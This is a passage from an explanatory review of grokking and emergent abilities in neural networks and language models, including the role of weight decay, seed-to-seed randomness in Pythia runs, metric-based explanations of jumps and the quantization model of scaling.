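Early in training, a network can behave almost like a linear model:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ denotes the starting weights, w denotes the current weights, and ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly the output for input x responds to each weight at the start. Researchers call this lazy training because the features stay close to their random initialisation. Those features may be enough to fit the training set but useless for new inputs. If the network later learns better features, it generalises late.

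Kumar and colleagues controlled this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With a large α, tiny changes in the weights can fit the training data, so the features barely change at first. Raising α lengthened the delay before generalisation and lowering it removed the delay, even in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. In that transformer, weight decay seems to determine whether the network generalises in a reasonable time, while α determines whether it memorises first.

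This account also explains why grokking needs an intermediate amount of data. In one task, learning a quadratic function of D inputs, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, but one that learns features needs only on the order of D. Late generalisation is possible when the number of examples falls between the two.

### The same curve from simpler models

Delayed generalisation does not require learned features. Xu and colleagues proved that it occurs in ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay. When the model has more weights than training examples, some combinations of weights have no effect on the training answers but do affect new ones. The training data can't correct the random starting values of these combinations, so only weight decay removes them. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. Shrinking them to 1% of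 their starting size takes about 4.6/(ηλ) steps, so a tenth of the weight decay makes the wait ten times as long.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same inverse relation for linear models trained with momentum. The relation also roughly fits one set of experiments with real networks. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned addition and multiplication together reached 90% accuracy on held-out sums after about 16,300 steps at weight decay 0.5 and 98,000 steps at 0.1. Weight decay times the number of steps stays between about 8,100 and 9,800 across all the settings from 0.1 to 0.5, but is about 13,300 at 1.0. Within one training set-up, the number of steps before grokking can therefore be roughly predictable, but at least one completed run is needed to fix the scale.

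Other simple models grok with no weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, gave a model one faint but perfectly reliable clue, of strength ε, and hundreds of random features that help only with the training examples. The model fits many of these examples quickly using the random features. It learns the clue slowly, because the clue's coefficient is a product of two weights and grows along roughly the same logistic curve as the two interacting heads in the earlier toy calculation. The final coefficient is:

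θ = max(0, 1 − λ/(εq))

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. Without weight decay θ reaches 1, its ideal value, but if λ is at least εq the model never learns the clue. Weight decay is thus unnecessary here, and too much of it prevents generalisation.

These models produce similar learning curves for different reasons, so the curve alone cannot show why a network grokked. There is fairly good evidence that weight decay drives cleanup in the transformer that learned addition modulo 113, but this does not show that it drives every case of grokking. Leon (2026) reviews rival explanations in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* and concludes that there is still no unified explanation.

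### Grokking in language-model pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They compared ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its training. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialist knowledge. Test performance typically improved some time after the loss on related training passages had levelled off, and the delay varied between groups of passages.

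Unlike the small networks that grokked, OLMoE trained on most passages only about once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its loss on a passage can therefore become low before it has trained on that passage. A "memorised" passage is then one that the model predicts well, possibly because it has generalised from other text.

The jumps in the matched groups are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the grouping guarantees a sharp rise. Li and colleagues focused on test questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently, and grouped them by the checkpoint at which this began. Every question in a group must therefore have been answered incorrectly at the checkpoint just before. The delay is more informative, but the researchers could date it only roughly from ten checkpoints, and it depends on how they matched training passages to test questions.

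OLMoE also changed internally after the loss on these passages had levelled off. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only a few of its many subnetworks. As training continued, different passages took more similar routes through these subnetworks, and this similarity correlated with test performance. This suggests that the model was learning more shared ways to process text, but the study does not show that the change in routes improved the answers.

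## How jumps during training relate to jumps across model sizes (June 2022 to 2026)

Nanda and colleagues call a new capability emergent whether it comes from adding weights, training data or training steps, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* uses the word only for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. In one of its examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. The threshold therefore can't depend on the task alone, and the paper says better training data may lower it.

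Each point in a plot of performance against model size usually comes from a single finished run, so the plot can't show when the skill appeared during training or whether the same model would have acquired it with another seed. Both matter because a sudden jump during training can produce a jump across model sizes.

### From one kind of jump to the other

Suppose that a skill appears suddenly in every run, that doubling the size of the model halves the number of steps this typically takes, and that every run stops at step 150,000. With invented numbers:

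| Weights | Typical step at which the skill appears | Typical run at step 150,000 | Chance of success if timing varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 400,000 | absent | 0 |
| 200 million | 200,000 | absent | 1/3 |
| 400 million | 100,000 | present | 2/3 |
| 800 million | 50,000 | present | 1 |

A plot of the finished models would show a jump between 200 and 400 million weights, although nothing special happens between those sizes. If every run continued to step 300,000, the jump would move to between 100 and 200 million.

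The last column assumes that a run is equally likely to need half the typical number of steps, the typical number or twice as many. The chance of success then rises steadily with model size. But a single run either learns the skill or doesn't, so a plot with one run per size would still show a jump, at a size that depends on chance.

Assuming a common stopping point is realistic, since in many families of language models every size is trained on the same amount of data. The open question is whether larger models learn skills earlier in training.

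### Fifty runs of Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. One prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, so the next token should be 9. They dated the skill to the first checkpoint where the model gave the right token the highest probability.

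Some runs of the smaller models never reached that point, but all twenty runs at 160 and 410 million weights did. Larger models got there earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size. The results were similar for three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right one of two people's names at the end of a sentence. Earlier learning in larger models and random timing are the two features of the invented example.

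To find out what had changed when a skill appeared, the team recorded how much each head copied from each position (its attention pattern) in the first checkpoint that had the skill. They then imposed these patterns on the checkpoint just before it, without changing any weights. Imposing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the increase in the correct token's probability.

This is causal evidence that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns. However, the team had picked those 16 heads because changing them raised the same probability on the same prompt, which biases the result towards a large effect. The two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the experiment can't show why the skill did not appear much earlier.

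Experiments with artificial sequences help explain the wait. Small transformers spent longer on a plateau when the sequences were longer, and made no progress in 10,000 steps on the longest ones. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention heads towards the right positions, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps for every sequence length. Giving a network more heads also lowered its final loss, perhaps because each head searches for a useful pattern independently. This might explain why larger language models learn sooner. But adding layers did not help on one of the two artificial tasks and sometimes made learning much worse, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation.

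All these models have fewer than half a billion weights, and the tasks are simple. It is an open question whether harder skills in much larger models follow the same pattern.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

If chance decides whether a model has a skill at the end of training, repeated runs at the same model size should split into groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the runs formed one cluster with low scores and another with high scores.

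The most common score jumped at a certain model size, much like the scaling curve of an emergent ability. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually over the same sizes, except between two and three layers, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. The researchers interpret this exception as a minimum capacity for the task. That minimum is well below the size at which most runs succeed. A real threshold can therefore exist, but a plot with one run per size may show it in the wrong place.

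These failures differ from those in the invented example. Every network had finished learning its training sums, so the unsuccessful ones had probably learned a method that works only for the lengths in their training data. More training might not have helped, although networks can still improve after fitting their training set, as in grokking.

A larger model may also apply a wrong rule more consistently. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English grammar rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the word-order rule.

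Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team started from trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score from random guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%.

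A model that scores near zero on a test with four options has failed to answer in the required format, since guessing would score about 25%. These clusters therefore mostly reflect whether a model relearned the format. All 80 of the larger models relearned it with 10% exam questions, but they also trained for five epochs instead of two, so size may not be the only reason. The evidence that the chance of success changes gradually with size comes from the small transformers, because Qwen2.5 was tested at only two sizes. Each Qwen2.5 model also kept most of its pretrained weights, which probably makes the runs more alike than 80 full training runs would be.

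### Can the scoring create the jump?

In April 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is pᴸ. For five digits:

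| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but when only perfect answers count, most of the gain appears at the end. Multiple-choice accuracy can have a similar effect, because it changes only when the right option becomes the model's top choice.

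The researchers tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. A larger test set showed that even the smallest models got some answers completely right. In BIG-Bench, the collection of tests that includes the arithmetic example above, the researchers also found that two of the 39 metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities. Re-scoring the same answers is stronger evidence than this percentage, because metrics that many tests use would account for many of the jumps anyway.

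*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already raised the possibility that jumps appear because scoring gives no partial credit. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But the paper argued that a lack of partial credit can't fully explain the jumps, because they also occur on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answered this argument by re-scoring multiple-choice tests on which LaMDA had shown jumps. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities.

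The later studies still find jumps or clusters on continuous measures. In the Pythia runs, the probability of the right token rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. This challenges Schaeffer's account, in which that probability should change smoothly. But probability is also a nonlinear function of the loss, so it can rise sharply even when the loss falls steadily. If the loss on a token fell steadily from 8 nats to 0, its probability would rise from 0.03% to 2% in the first half of the fall and from 2% to 100% in the second. Plotting the loss would better test how sudden the change is.

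For each long sum, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the hardest token, and the runs still fell into clusters. The Qwen2.5 models trained on 10% exam questions also formed separate groups when scored by loss, and a statistical test made a single group very unlikely (p < 0.001). Because these clusters appear in the loss, a pass mark can't have created them, so Schaeffer's objection explains only some of the published jumps.

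### One loss threshold for several sizes

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models at the same pretraining loss instead of the same size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The exam results also held on continuous measures, including the Brier score.

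At a given loss, the three models had about the same scores, so longer training and greater size look like two routes to the same place. With a fixed number of training tokens, the loss falls with the number of weights N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the lowest loss that size alone can achieve, and N₀ and α are constants. A skill that appears when the loss falls below η then appears at the size N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). A threshold reached during training thus becomes a threshold in size.

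The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens. It marks where scores started to improve, and they climbed gradually from there. The loss also doesn't determine every skill in every run. Zhao and colleagues found that the training loss of 80 runs formed one smooth group, while their loss on exam questions split into several.

### A smooth total made of small jumps

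Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, suggested that the smooth fall in total loss is the sum of many small phase changes at different times. This would explain why the curve is smooth even if many skills appear suddenly. Their evidence came from toy tasks such as five-digit addition, where the loss on each digit of the answer drops separately.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently needed skills first. If text calls for the k-th skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), a network with the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^−α. That leads to two predictions:

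- A network with N weights has room for a number of skills proportional to N, so its remaining loss falls as N^−α.
- If rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn, S training steps are enough for a number of skills proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), and the remaining loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)).

Each skill then appears suddenly, both during training and as network size increases, while the total loss falls smoothly in both cases. The researchers confirmed this with 500 artificial puzzles of unequal frequency, in which a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each puzzle. Each puzzle also remained unsolved in networks below roughly a certain size. In this model, small networks lack a skill because they have no room for it, whereas in the invented example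 they only needed more time.

The match with real language models is looser. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on several skills, but this makes their hypothesis hard to refute because it would fit both sudden and gradual improvement. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that their model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

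Almost any smooth curve can be written as a sum of small steps, so smoothness alone is no evidence for hidden jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such jumps in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They split each change in loss by training example and by the direction in which the weights had moved, then grouped examples whose loss changed at the same time. In a small transformer that added three-digit numbers, 97% of one group were digits that required carrying a one. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, such digits made up at most 51% of any group. In a three-layer model trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups that shared a grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

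This is good evidence that a smooth loss can hide structure. But the jumps were in the part of the loss due to one direction, and the full loss on the same examples often stayed smooth. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also warns that even a sudden gain on a whole task may combine several partial skills.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The jumps differ in what improves and in how they depend on size:

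| Jump | What improves | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking | held-out accuracy, after the training loss is already low | larger networks generalise sooner, but memorise sooner still |
| Gain in in-context learning | predictions late in a text, as the training loss falls | little, in models with more than one layer |
| Single-prompt skills in Pythia | probability of one correct token | larger models improve earlier on average |
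| Scale-based emergence | test scores of finished models | absent in smaller models, present in larger ones |

The gain in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues measured came after about the same number of tokens, and was about the same size, in every model with more than one layer. This differs from the invented example. A plot of finished models would show a gap between one-layer and two-layer models but no threshold at larger sizes. The similar timing seems to conflict with the Pythia results, where larger models learned to repeat a sequence earlier in training.

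The two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues averaged the loss over many texts, so they could detect a general tendency to use repetition long before a model got any particular prompt right. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the right token first became the most probable one on a single prompt, and this point in training varied even between prompts for the same task. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one time and when to apply copying at another. If so, induction heads could form at about the same time in models of all sizes, while larger models could learn sooner to rely on them in a given prompt.

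Their results for word completion fit this explanation. That task is the closest to what an induction head does, and even small models learned it early. But the checkpoints are too far apart to confirm the explanation or rule it out. At Pythia's 2.1 million tokens per step, Olsson's window would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400, which includes only the checkpoint at step 2,000. A direct test would measure Olsson's score and success on single prompts in the same runs, with more frequent checkpoints.

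Grokking also differs from the other jumps during training because it comes after the network has fitted its training set. The other jumps are drops in the training loss, though they may be too small to stand out in the total. The mechanism may still be similar, since Nanda and colleagues turned one kind of jump into the other by changing the amount of data.

Size also affects grokking in a way that the invented example would not predict. Song and Ye, who found that small networks can learn modular division without the delay that larger ones show, explain this by comparing two times. The generalisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to get 99% of the held-out equations right. The memorisation time is the number it needs to fit an equally large training set with random answers, which it can only memorise. For a network with P weights and a table for the prime p, they fitted these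 formulas:

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

memorisation time = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

Here f is the share of the network's storage capacity, about 0.785 bits per weight, that memorising the training set would take up. For p = 97, half the table comes to about 30,900 bits, which gives these approximate times in epochs:

| Weights | Memorisation time | Generalisation time | Which is faster |
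|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 6,000 | 370 | generalisation |
| 160,000 | 130 | 170 | memorisation |
| 320,000 | 20 | 79 | memorisation |
| 640,000 | 8 | 36 | memorisation |

Increasing a network from 80,000 to 160,000 weights makes it memorise about 45 times as fast but generalise only about twice as fast. Networks above the size at which memorising and generalising take equally long will grok, meaning they memorise the equations first and find the rule later. Smaller networks find the rule before they could have memorised the equations, unless they are too small to do either in the time allowed.

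Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes at which consistent grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988. The observed size was typically about 32% below the prediction, so the predictions capture the trend better than the exact threshold. One weakness is that networks may also memorise while the researchers are measuring their generalisation time.

Larger networks generalise sooner here, as in the Pythia runs. But a plot of final accuracy against size would show no jump at the grokking threshold, because the only new effect there is the delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

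In very large networks, memorisation can hardly get any faster, while generalisation continues to speed up, so the fitted curves cross a second time. Grokking therefore occurs only in a band of sizes. This band narrows as the prime grows and should disappear at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). In the experiments, the largest prime at which any size grokked with every seed was 191.
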